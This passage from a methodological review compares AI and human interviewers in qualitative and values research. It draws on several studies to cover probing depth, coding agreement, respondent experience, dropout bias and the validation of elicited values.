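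The description of WiseLLama doesn't mention the 500 participants or their graph. The training method keeps the format of the values cards, but a language model, rather than people, identifies what matters in each situation. The Meaning Alignment Institute warns that the resulting understanding of values may not match real ethical considerations. It published no accompanying paper, and its description of the model includes no test results. No one has published an evaluation of any model trained on a moral graph, so nobody knows whether the interviews, edges and rankings would improve a chatbot's answers.

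Since then, the Meaning Alignment Institute has mostly written about other subjects. Its newsletter covered "model integrity" in December 2024 and, in June 2025, a proposal for AI intermediaries that would bargain with companies on behalf of groups of consumers. In July 2025 it announced full-stack alignment, a research programme to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that use them.

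In their 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues argue for thick models of value, which are structured representations that distinguish values from passing wants and include some account of how values fit together. Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation. They suggest that AI agents representing the public could one day use moral graphs to negotiate limits on companies' plans faster than human regulators can. They concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. In a footnote, they say that using the winning values to produce a chatbot's responses is not part of Moral Graph Elicitation. They leave open whether attentional policies collected from people can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

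## Whether a model probes as deeply as a human interviewer

Researchers depend on an interviewer to get past a person's first answer. Sceptics accept that a language model can write fluent follow-up questions, but they doubt that this is enough. Their reasons are that a question can fit the conversation and still be generic, and that people who answer more questions may write more without explaining themselves any better.

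*Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation that illustrates the problem. A chatbot asked an employee of a technology company how important it was that AI systems don't harm people. The employee said it was extremely important that an AI not intentionally cause emotional harm. The chatbot asked what steps would prevent this, then for an example of emotional harm. The employee replied that an AI shouldn't call an overweight person fat or tell a suicidal teenager that there is nothing to live for.

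Every answer is relevant and the examples are detailed, but the chatbot never asked why emotional harm mattered so much to this person. They might have been thinking of a friend or their employer's reputation. A laddering interviewer would have tried to find out the reason before moving on.

### Asking everyone to elaborate

Cuevas and colleagues tested whether follow-up questions written by a model bring out more than fixed ones. The 399 participants, all US employees of a large technology company, took part during working hours. Each talked to one of three randomly assigned chatbots about three values for AI systems, such as safety or human autonomy. After each main question, the chatbot asked two follow-ups. The first chatbot always asked people to elaborate and to give an example. The second used GPT-3.5-turbo to write follow-ups based on the person's answers. The third did the same,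 but also began with a warm-up question and ended with a summary that people could correct.

| | Fixed follow-ups | Follow-ups by a model | Follow-ups by a model, plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (11-point scale) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Minutes spent | 12.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Words written | 258 | 255 | 242 |

People clearly preferred the model's questions, but they didn't write any more in reply.

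Two researchers read 39 of the conversations to find out whether respondents wrote anything deeper. They divided each conversation into three segments, each with a main question and its two follow-ups, and coded all 117 segments. Some of their measures came from earlier research on chatbots, such as whether an answer was relevant and specific. Others came from Small and Calarco, whose handbook Geiecke and Jaravel also used for their prompt. A segment met the standard for cognitive empathy if it contained the person's reason for a belief, and for palpability if it contained concrete evidence.

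On the older measures, about 87% of segments were fully relevant and 52% got the top score for specificity. But only 32% contained the person's reason, and 22% contained palpable evidence. The last two figures did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, so people who got a scripted request to elaborate explained themselves about as often as people who got a tailored question.

This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it separates the benefit of a well-chosen question from the benefit of asking people to keep going. The result for length is solid because it uses all 399 people, but the result for reasons is weaker because each chatbot had only 39 coded segments. If the model had raised the share of segments containing a reason from 30% to 45%, the researchers would probably have missed it.

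The transcripts suggest why the model did no better. It was instructed to identify the person's opinion, the reasons they had given and what they had left unexplained before writing a question, but it often didn't ask why. When it asked for something specific, it tended to ask for proposals, such as ways that AI systems could better promote human autonomy. People can answer such questions at length without mentioning their own lives. The model with the short prompt at the exhibition also tended to ask visitors for ideas.

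The topic may also have limited people's answers. Few people have a personal story about human autonomy and AI, and those who do may not want to share it with a chatbot at work. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that chatbots like theirs are "adaptive surveyors" and not automated interviewers. But nobody in the study talked to a human interviewer, so we don't know whether a person asking about the same values would have got a reason more than 32% of the time.

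### Can a model recognise a reason?

Cuevas and colleagues had hoped that a model could code the remaining conversations. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 the coding guide, with varying numbers of worked examples, and compared the models' codes with the human codes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The table gives the best result from six combinations of model and number of examples.

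| Measure | Best agreement with human codes (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Natural flow of the follow-ups | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.30 |
| Palpability | 0.29 |
| Specificity | 0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.10 |

The models did worst on the measure closest to laddering, which was whether an answer contained the person's reason. They could hardly detect this, and the researchers gave up on using them as coders. Geiecke and Jaravel got much better agreement from a later model, but that model only had to record which subjects people had named as sources of meaning.

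Poor judgment of reasons would be a serious problem for an interviewer as well as a coder. An interviewer that can't recognise a reason can't determine whether to ask for one or when it has reached the end of a chain. LadderTeam and Moral Graph Elicitation both leave such judgments to a model.

These figures come from models that are now several generations old, and Cuevas and colleagues expected that newer ones might do better. Anyone who uses a current model to decide when an interview is deep enough could repeat the check with little work by having two people code a hundred segments.

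### Eleven interviews about democracy

In a small study published in 2025, Wuttke and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human interviewers. The participants were students in a survey methods seminar held over Zoom. After a 10-minute presentation on good interviewing, the researchers paired the students up and randomly assigned them roles. Students conducted six interviews with each other about politics and democracy, and GPT-4 conducted five with other students using the same questionnaire.

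Two research assistants checked everything the interviewers said against the written guidelines. They counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview. The AI interviews lasted longer, 22 minutes on average compared with 16, so the AI committed fewer violations per minute. Both counts are high, which suggests that the guidelines were hard to follow.

The AI and the students tended to make different mistakes. Students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer to check their understanding, and for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. The AI accounted for 67% of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it, and for 88% of the failures to follow up on surprising or unclear answers.

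That last mistake matters most for depth, because a good interviewer would slow down when an answer is surprising or unclear. The model had followed up properly in earlier tests, and Wuttke and colleagues think that small changes to the prompt caused the problem. If so, prompt changes could easily fix the problem or reintroduce it. A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve it, since the same team later found that GPT-5 probed too much.

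Other coders rated the respondents' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the AI scored slightly higher for relevance (4.6 versus 4.3) and clarity (4.3 versus 3.9). Answers to the students scored higher for specificity (3.6 versus 3.1) and engagement (3.2 versus 2.6). Wuttke and colleagues describe the overall quality as similar. With eleven interviews, any of these differences could be due to chance.

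The answers to the AI were about 60% longer than those to the human interviewers, though less specific. Their length depended heavily on technical problems. Everyone spoke to the human interviewers, while most people typed at least some of their answers to the AI because its audio recording was unreliable. Typed answers averaged 21 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 63 for the one person who spoke throughout. With only five people, the average mostly reflects whose audio recording worked, so it is weak evidence that longer answers aren't necessarily deeper.

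### Twice as many questions, shorter answers

*Can AI interview?*, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by having everyone type. The researchers recruited students on a university campus in Copenhagen, randomly assigned each to a human or an AI interviewer, and told them which. The students sat in one room and the human interviewers in another, and both used the same chat window. The analysis covers 41 interviews, 20 by the AI and 21 by humans.

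All the interviews followed the same guide. Students described one occasion when they needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask for it. The guide had six open questions about each occasion, with suggested probes and a limit on how many probes the interviewer could use. The two human interviewers had some training or research experience but were not experts. The AI interviewer was OpenHermes 2.5, which has about 7 billion parameters and is tiny compared with commercial models. The researchers chose it so that they could run it themselves and keep the interviews confidential.

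| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Seconds to produce a question | 3 | 39 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI got about 65% more text from each student than human interviewers did. The median interview lasted a little under 29 minutes with the AI and a little over 28 with a human. The extra text came entirely from the AI asking more questions. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

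The number of questions also depends partly on how many probes the researchers allowed. Seven of the 20 AI interviews used every probe the guide allowed, for a total of 44 questions each. A human who has to type each question can't ask that many in half an hour. The AI would lose most of this advantage in a spoken interview.

Some of the AI's questions seem to have been unwelcome. Both groups had a button for skipping a question, but only five students used it, all in the AI group, for a total of 22 times. The researchers suggest that repeated probing may have become tedious, but also that skipping a machine's question may feel less rude.

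### How large a difference could the study have missed?

The researchers found no significant difference in specificity, but they do not claim that the two kinds of interview were equally specific. The interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favour of humans to 0.36 in favour of the AI. The results are therefore compatible with a human advantage of up to 0.71 points, which would be considerable on a five-point scale where 3 means "somewhat specific" and 4 means "mostly specific". The half-point gap that Wuttke and colleagues found also falls within the interval.

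The ratings were also imprecise. Two people independently scored a sample of 395 questions and answers, and gave the same specificity score 53% of the time. Their agreement fell just short of the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. We can be more confident that there was no meaningful difference in relevance, but nearly every answer got a 5, so this shows only that students stayed on the subject.

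On the first day of the study, the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the subject. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day, a sixth of the 24 they conducted, and revised the system, so the results cover only the AI when it was working. That is a reasonable way to test what such a system can do, but somebody running a large study could lose far more interviews before noticing a similar fault.

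The researchers kept the four human interviews from the same day. These happened to be less specific than the later human interviews, averaging 3.2 compared with 3.9, so keeping them made the human interviewers look worse. When the researchers left out the whole day, the interval extended to 0.94 points in favour of humans. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that a small model anyone can run gets many on-topic answers. It doesn't establish that those answers are as specific as the ones a person would get.

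Gårdhus and colleagues report slightly different figures for the same interviews in their description of the AInterviewer platform, including a specificity of 3.5 for the AI. Because the interviews are the same, these figures aren't a second piece of evidence. They also say that they are now testing a much larger open model and that it writes better probes.

*Can AI interview?* claims to be the first direct comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews, but Wuttke and colleagues had already randomly assigned people to AI and human interviewers and had coders rate the answers. They also claimed to be the first, and *Can AI interview?* borrows their approach to scoring specificity. Its footnote says that Geiecke and Jaravel didn't compare AI with human interviewers, but the blind grading they added from summer 2025 included both. *Can AI interview?* does improve on Wuttke and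 colleagues' study by having both groups type and by reporting how large a difference it could have missed.

### Ski resorts and hair salons

Software developers interview future users to find out what a new system has to do, and researchers have catalogued the mistakes these interviewers make. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, used this catalogue to assess an interviewer based on GPT-4o. In 33 interviews, students played either the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of a ski resort business. For some students, the interviewer had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", and for others it had a long prompt that included a five-step guide to interviewing.

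Students then rated how much each interview suffered from particular mistakes, such as asking overlong questions or failing to summarize at the end. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 18 interviews from an earlier study, conducted by students who had learned about common mistakes. Overall, the AI made about as many mistakes as the students. It was better at summarizing and at asking people which features mattered most.

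This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because it involved different participants and raters. The earlier students also interviewed aloud, while the AI typed. And an interviewer can avoid every mistake in the catalogue without finding out why somebody wants a feature.

Korn and colleagues also counted how many of the requirements in the role descriptions the AI uncovered, such as features the software needed. There were 12 for the ski resort and 8 for the salon. With the short prompt, the AI fully uncovered 61% of them and partly uncovered another 13%. There is no matching figure for human interviewers, so we can't tell whether this is good. The researchers could count only because they knew the right answers in advance, as in LadderTeam's simulations.

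Korn and colleagues classified the AI's questions by whether they built on the conversation or could have come from a list or template. With the short prompt, 60% of the questions built on the conversation, but only 43% did with the long prompt, which gave detailed instructions. The criticism that models ask generic questions is therefore partly right, but how generic the questions are depends on the prompt.

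But questions that build on the conversation don't necessarily go deeper. When the salon owner mentioned supplies, the AI asked whether the software should track stock, warn when it ran low or manage orders. That's useful for writing software, but it leads to more features rather than to why the owner wants them. A laddering interviewer would have asked what was so bad about running out.

### Suggesting questions to a human interviewer

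A model could also help a human interviewer instead of replacing one. In *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 people with some interviewing experience, ten of whom they classed as novices in qualitative methods. Each participant led an interview on a subject they knew well, while a researcher sat in as a second interviewer and asked follow-up questions written by a model.

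Zhang and colleagues studied how the lead interviewers perceived the questions and the help. They conclude that models should complement human judgment rather than replace it. Their design can show whether interviewers find the suggestions useful, but not whether respondents explain themselves better, which would require comparing interviews with and without the model.

This arrangement makes sense if models can produce questions quickly but are poor at judging whether an answer contains a reason. The person could then decide which question to ask and when to stop. Novices would probably benefit most, because they struggle to listen and think of the next question at the same time. But every interview would still need a human interviewer, and in this study it needed two, so the arrangement wouldn't allow much larger samples. Researchers could use it to conduct a few dozen careful interviews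 and check whether thousands of cheaper ones had missed anything.

### What a specificity score leaves out

Most of these studies measured length, specificity or relevance. An interview can do well on all three without getting closer to what the person values, which laddering is meant to uncover.

Suppose the person who preferred the 12-ounce wine cooler gave the following answers. The first is invented, and the other two paraphrase what the respondent said.

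| Answer | Specificity | Gives a reason? | Level in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I buy two 12-ounce bottles, always peach, from the corner shop on Fridays | High | No | Attribute |
| The bigger bottle gets warm and I have to throw the rest away | Medium | Yes | Consequence |
| I'm in charge of the family budget and have to see that it's spent right | Low | Yes | Value |

All three answers are relevant, and the first is as long as the others. A coder scoring for specificity would probably give the highest score to the answer that reveals least about why the person wants the small bottle. Specificity can therefore fall as an interviewer gets closer to a value. If human interviewers do get more specific answers, as the two randomized studies weakly suggest, that wouldn't show that they are better at laddering.

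Cognitive empathy comes closer to measuring depth, because it records whether the person gave a reason. But Cuevas and colleagues scored it as yes or no for a whole segment, so someone who said only that the bottle gets warm would get the same score as someone who went on to talk about the family budget.

Another problem is that coders who score one question and answer at a time miss the context, as the Copenhagen researchers acknowledge. "Because it's my job" might be an evasion, or it might be the end of a long explanation about looking after a family. A chain consists of links between answers, so coders have to read the whole conversation to judge it.

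Specificity is more relevant to Moral Graph Elicitation, because a vague answer gives the model little to put on a values card. But a person could score 5 for specificity by describing in great detail how they compare prices, without mentioning anything they care about for its own sake.

None of the studies described here compared how often human and AI interviewers reach a value. Rietz came closest by counting links to values, but his study had no human interviewers. The existing evidence shows that an AI interviewer gets plenty of relevant text, but not whether it is better or worse than a person at getting to a value.

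### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question directly by randomly assigning people to one of three interviewers: a human trained in laddering, a current language model with a carefully tested prompt, or a script that asks "why is that important to you?" after every answer. Cuevas and colleagues' result is the reason to include the script. If the script did as well as the model, the model's ability to tailor its questions would add nothing.

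Everyone would start from the same kind of choice and have the same maximum time. They should all speak or all type, and ideally the researchers would run the trial both ways, because typing slows people down more than it slows a model. The trial should include at least a dozen human interviewers, since results from only two may reflect those two people more than humans in general. Each interviewer, human or model, would decide when a chain was finished, because knowing when to stop is part of the skill.

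The main result would be the share of respondents who reached at least one value that is not merely instrumental. Human coders would have to judge this, at least until somebody shows that models can, and they would read whole conversations without knowing who asked the questions. Since a model's style is easy to recognise, somebody could first rewrite all the questions in the same plain wording. Other coders would then read the original questions and reject any value that the interviewer mentioned first. Otherwise an interviewer could do well by guessing a value and getting the respondent to agree. The researchers should also ask respondents about their values again some weeks later, because a value made up to satisfy the interviewer shouldn't count.

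Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose human interviewers reach a value with 75% of respondents, and we want to know if the model does so with only 65%. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more in practice, because people who share an interviewer tend to have similar interviews. With 20 people in each group, as in Copenhagen, researchers could reliably detect a difference only if the model's rate were about 35% or lower.

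At 60 to 75 minutes per interview, the human group alone would take 330 to more than 400 hours. That is expensive for a study of method, though less so for a company planning to train a model on the results. A smaller trial could first compare only the model and the script, which need no human interviewers. If the model reached values no more often than a script of only "why" questions, researchers would have little reason to pay for the full study.

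## What it is like to be interviewed by a model

AQR warns that laddering can be stressful, and this applies even to the wine-cooler interview, where one more "why" about the family budget might have brought up a debt or an argument at home. A trained interviewer who heard the respondent's voice tighten could stop, or change the subject and come back later.

A model could easily miss such a sign. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI interviewers that speak with people aloud. They explain that these systems usually turn speech into text before the language model receives it, so the model has to infer the speaker's tone from the words. Programs that detect emotion in a voice have had mixed results, and the reviewers found no research on whether AI interviewers can build rapport. Three of the four reviewers work at the company VKL Research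 and co-wrote one of the three main studies they rely on, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

They recommend AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, which people may not discuss honestly with a human, and for studies in which emotion isn't central and follow-up questions matter little. An interview about values can easily be both sensitive and emotional, and laddering consists almost entirely of follow-up questions.

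Most of the evidence about respondents' experience comes from gentler interviews, in which a model asks for more detail on subjects like migration policy or software work. This evidence is only a rough guide to how people would react to a model that keeps asking why.

### Voice, chat or a choice

In autumn 2025, Wuttke and colleagues used AI to interview members of two online survey panels in Germany about migration, and published the results in June 2026. They randomly assigned 317 people to speak with the interviewer, 376 to type, and 346 to choose between the two, of whom 249 chose to type and 97 to speak. After the interview, everyone was supposed to fill in an ordinary questionnaire about migration and then rate both.

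Respondents rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, clear, impartial, motivating and compassionate, though compassion was rated lower than the rest. Fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. In both modes, people found the interview more engaging than the questionnaire, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. So most people who finished seem to have felt heard.

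Many of the people interviewed by a model would still rather have the questionnaire next time. This preference was strongest among people who had typed. People who had chosen voice strongly preferred the interview, while those who had to use voice were more likely to want the questionnaire. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that researchers should let respondents choose. That seems sensible, but people who choose to talk to a machine probably like doing so already, so we can't tell how much the choice itself improved their experience.

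The two modes also differed in how well they worked and how much people said.

| | Voice | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Had no problems giving answers | 56% | 79% |
| Had no problems receiving questions | 72% | 83% |
| Average length in minutes | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Average words per person | 609 | 300 |
| Average words in the tenth answer | 42 | 16 |

The voice and chat interviewers ran on different models and had different interfaces, so these differences don't come only from speaking or typing.

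### Shorter and shorter answers

Typed answers shrank from an average of just over 50 words near the beginning of the interview to 16 by the tenth turn, while spoken answers stayed at 40 to 44 words until about the thirteenth. Both groups had the same main questions, so easier questions towards the end probably don't explain the difference. Wuttke and colleagues attribute it to the effort of typing.

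This is a serious problem for laddering, because the value comes at the end of the chain. If typed answers shrink in the same way, respondents will write 50 words about the bottle and only 16 about the family. But people don't always tire in typed interviews. Chopra and Haaland's respondents kept up their effort through much longer ones.

Speaking is less tiring, but people still notice how long an interview takes. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues used the same AI interviewer for a shorter and a longer phone survey. The two groups gave similar ratings at the end of the call, but in a separate follow-up survey, those who had done the shorter version rated the experience more highly. People may have been polite in the first rating because it was part of the interviewer's own survey. If so, the ratings AI interviewers collect about themselves are probably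 too high.

### The cost of one follow-up

To find out how probing affects respondents, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to three versions of a short survey about their country's biggest problem, the economy, their main news source and their job. One group got no follow-up questions. A chatbot told the second group how it had classified each answer and asked whether that was right. It asked the third group for more detail, for example with "Could you be more specific?" The chatbot used a version of GPT-3, an old model, and could ask only one follow-up per question.

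Requests for detail made people's answers about the country's problems and the economy substantially more specific, and more likely to include a reason. They also lengthened the survey from an average of three minutes to six. People found the longer version slightly harder, more frustrating and less satisfying, with each rating changing by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking people to confirm a classification didn't affect their ratings.

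People probably mind requests for detail less when the question fits what they said, since Cuevas and colleagues' respondents were happier with tailored follow-ups than with scripted ones. We would expect laddering to become stressful during a long chain of follow-ups about the same answer, which neither experiment tested.

Requests for detail also raised the chance of quitting by two to three percentage points, but only at the first question. Barari and colleagues suggest that people either got used to the follow-ups or had already left because they couldn't stand them. Their dropout figures are not entirely consistent. They count 88 dropouts in one group with follow-ups and 43 in the group without, but they attribute the 88 to the confirmation questions, which they estimate didn't make people more likely to leave.

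### How an interview gets a better rating by losing people

Barari and colleagues warn that their satisfaction ratings are almost certainly too positive, because people who hated the survey were less likely to reach the rating questions.

Suppose 100 people start an interview. If they all finished, 80 would rate it 4 out of 5, and the other 20 would find it intrusive and rate it 1. The average rating depends on how many of those 20 finish.

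| People who finish | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | (80 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 | 3.4 |
| 85, after 15 unhappy people leave | (80 × 4 + 5 × 1) / 85 | 3.8 |
| 80, after all 20 unhappy people leave | (80 × 4) / 80 | 4.0 |

An interviewer that pressed people harder could therefore get a better rating by driving away everyone who objected. If all 100 people also filled in a questionnaire and rated it 3.6 on average, it would look worse than an interview that 15 of them had abandoned, even though the group as a whole liked the questionnaire better.

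In Barari and colleagues' experiment, dropouts can't have changed the average rating much. The group with 88 dropouts lost about six percentage points more of its members than the group without follow-ups. If all of those extra people would have given the worst possible rating, including them would lower the average by about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the effect the researchers measured but still small.

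The ratings in Wuttke and colleagues' study are much more vulnerable to bias from missing respondents, because only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview (55%) remained in the analysis. The researchers couldn't match the interview to the questionnaire for about a quarter of the original group, because respondents had to copy an ID number by hand. Others quit or gave fewer than five answers. The analysis included 57% of the people who were assigned or chose chat, and 52% of those who were assigned or chose voice. These percentages combine technical losses with people who gave up, and Wuttke and colleagues report that giving up was most common among people who had to use voice.

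Of the people Wuttke and colleagues kept in their main analysis, 1% reported major problems starting the interview, compared with 31% of those they left out. The 31% doesn't include anyone who closed the window before reaching the question about technical problems. Better software could probably prevent much of this loss, but we can't tell from the study whether anyone left because a question was too personal.

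Dropout is less likely to have skewed Chopra and Haaland's ratings because nearly all their respondents finished. Researchers who expect more people to quit could record the last question each person saw and offer a one-click rating as they leave. Barari and colleagues also suggest a skip button, like the one in the Copenhagen experiment, so that people can avoid one question without abandoning the rest. Researchers could then see from the skipped questions where the interviewer had gone too far.

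### Comfortable people, generic questions

*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, July 2026) describes two interviewers the researchers built with ChatGPT. One asked software professionals about refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The other asked professionals and students how they use AI in Scrum, a common way of organising software teams. Participants spoke to the interviewer for 10 to 15 minutes without a researcher present. The analysis covers 66 people in Brazil who finished and sent in their results, and the researchers have no record of how many others started and gave up.

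Of those who finished, 91% rated the experience positively and 89% would do it again. Their answers were less positive when the researchers asked them to tick any weaknesses they had noticed.

| Weakness | Share of the 66 participants |
|---|---|
| Questions too generic | 28.8% |
| Too little sensitivity to answers | 28.8% |
| Limited depth | 27.3% |
| Privacy concerns | 22.7% |
| Missed human interaction | 22.7% |
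| Repetitive questions | 19.7% |

Although 88% of respondents rated positively how well they could express their experiences and opinions, only 19.7% ticked that the follow-up questions had helped them give more detailed answers. People can apparently feel free to speak without finding the follow-up questions very helpful. Having time and no interruptions may be enough to make them feel that way, since 65% liked being able to answer at their own pace. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to depth, since a respondent could enjoy an interview because the interviewer never asked anything difficult.

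The interviewer also made more basic mistakes, such as treating one participant's cough as an answer. This is harmless in an interview about software, but someone who had just explained why they stopped speaking to their brother might not continue the interview.

### Does a machine make people more candid?

Some of Geiecke and Jaravel's respondents preferred an AI interviewer because they felt less judged, and 47% of Gheyi and colleagues' participants ticked that they felt less pressure than with a human researcher. Tirumala and colleagues cite many years of research suggesting that people are more open about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than with human interviewers. The usual explanation is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A woman might tell a human interviewer that she looks after her mother because family comes first, but a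 machine that she would feel guilty if she stopped. A laddering interview would arrive at a different value from each answer.

Even if a model doesn't judge what people say, the company that runs it may keep the transcript. Wuttke and colleagues' respondents had to agree that OpenAI and three other firms could process and store their data, possibly outside the European Union, although OpenAI would not train its models on it. Gheyi and colleagues' participants used their own ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI received the full conversations and could keep them and, depending on each person's settings, train on them. The instructions didn't explain this in detail. The researchers mostly received summaries written by the model, which participants could read before sending, and didn't systematically collect the full conversations.

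These two accounts of candour can both be right because they involve different fears. A man ashamed of how much he drinks may dread the look on an interviewer's face, while an employee who thinks her company is cheating its customers may worry more about who could read the transcript. Replacing the human with a model would help him but might make her more cautious. Gheyi and colleagues responsibly told participants not to reveal confidential information, but this also ruled out some of the most candid answers. Human interviewers also make recordings and may send them to a company for transcription, so the risk that others will read what was said isn't unique to AI.

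The advantage of not being judged may also shrink as AI interviewers become better at conversation. Older automated phone surveys played recorded questions and couldn't react to what people said. Tirumala and colleagues cite an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people revealed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. An interviewer that praises an answer, as GPT-4 often did in Wuttke and colleagues' earlier seminar study, gives people a reason to seek more praise. Even a neutral question like "why is that important to you?" can sound like a demand for justification when it is asked for the fourth time.

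There is little direct evidence on whether current AI interviewers get more honest answers. Gheyi and colleagues measured how much pressure people felt, not whether they told the truth, and had no human interviewers for comparison. Wuttke and colleagues planned to test whether people gave more authentic opinions by chat than by voice, using people's own reports of how accurate their answers were, but left the test out of the published analysis.

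To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer. They would truthfully tell half of each group that the transcript would stay on the university's computers, and the other half that a company would process and store it. The interviews would cover something people tend to hide, such as debt or heavy drinking. If fear of judgment matters most, people should admit more to the AI wherever the transcript goes. If storage matters most, they should admit less when a company gets the transcript, whether the interviewer is a human or an AI.

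Researchers can run the model themselves, as the Copenhagen team did, so that respondents have neither a human interviewer nor an outside company to worry about. But a model small enough to run this way may ask worse questions, which would make the interview less useful even if respondents feel safe.

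## Whether the recorded value is the respondent's own

An AI interviewer can record a value that isn't the respondent's own, even when the respondent is candid. The model may summarize the conversation badly, or the respondent may give a reason that isn't quite true. Nobody has a list of a person's real values to compare the record with, so researchers need indirect tests. Here is how four such tests would work for the person whose wine-cooler interview ended in "responsibility to family".

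| Test | What counts as a pass | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The respondent reads the summary and agrees with it | The wording is so broad that almost anyone would agree |
| Repetition | A second interview ends in the same value | The respondent remembers the first answer, or gives the reason most people give |
| Prediction | The record helps someone predict the respondent's later choices | The prediction works because of other facts, such as having three children |
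| Coding | An independent reader finds the same value in the transcript | The respondent made the value up, and the reader found it there |

### Agreeing with a summary

The easiest test is to ask respondents whether they recognize the recorded value as their own, and the endorsement figures from the 500-person trial of Moral Graph Elicitation depend on it. In the 399-person study at a technology company, 122 people saw a chatbot's summary of what they had said. Cuevas, Brown and colleagues (2023) report in *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, an early version of that study, that all but seven agreed with the summary. One researcher read the replies and decided which counted as agreement.

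This shows that the model rarely garbled what people had typed over the previous 15 minutes, but not that they had typed what they valued. The respondents were also at work, and disputing the summary meant more typing at the end of an unpaid task.

Before the chat, Cuevas and colleagues had everyone rate the importance of seven values for AI systems on a five-point scale. They could have run a stricter check by comparing each summary with those ratings, without asking respondents anything more, but they left that for later work.

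### Why general wording wins agreement

People tend to accept vague descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves. Psychologists have known about this since 1949 and call it the Barnum effect or the personal validation effect. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people often rate a description more highly when they think somebody wrote it about them, even if it is identical to a general one. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found fictitious predictions about their behaviour convincing, whether the supposed source was an AI, astrology or a personality test.

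People agree with a general summary partly because they supply the examples themselves. If a summary reads "You care about your responsibility to your family", one person will think of a household budget and another of a mother in a care home, and both will find it accurate. The sentence is also flattering, and rejecting it would mean denying that you care about your family. A narrower sentence, such as "You buy the small bottle because you're in charge of the family budget", is easier to disagree with.

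How much we learn from people's agreement with a summary depends on how often they agree with a wrong one. Suppose half of all summaries are right. If the wording is general, perhaps 97% of people accept a right summary and 85% accept a wrong one. Of the accepted summaries, 97 / (97 + 85), or 53%, are then right, barely more than the original 50%. If the wording is specific, perhaps 90% accept a right summary and 20% accept a wrong one, so 90 / (90 + 20), or 82%, of the accepted summaries are right. But people would accept 91% of the general summaries and only 55% of the specific ones, so a researcher who chose the wording with the higher acceptance rate would learn very little about whether the summaries are right.

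Researchers can find out how often people accept a wrong summary by showing them one. The report that cards represented 95% of participants well would be stronger evidence if the same people had also rated a stranger's card.

### Telling yourself from a decoy

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did use decoys. Its 20 participants, all in their twenties, texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a friend and didn't mention values, so the chats were very different from laddering. Participants also filled in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values.

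A model then answered five questions in each person's name. One was about wealth, one about community and individual freedom, and the participants had written the other three. The model answered each question four times, once each from the person's chats, their questionnaire scores, a random set of values, and the opposite of their views. Participants rated the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing what each was based on.

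| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Their own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People can evidently tell answers based on their own values from answers based on random ones, so their recognition is some evidence that the recorded values are theirs. But the answers based on random values still scored around the middle of the scale. Some participants said this was because the answers were nice, or general enough to fit any value.

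The ratings also don't separate what an answer said from how it sounded. The answers based on chats imitated each person's way of texting, so people may have recognised their own voice in an opinion they didn't hold. Respondents could likewise approve a values card because it uses their favourite phrases.

Finally, the model filled in Schwartz's questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats, and explained every answer. On the six-point scale, its answer was within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, while two random answers would be that close 44% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

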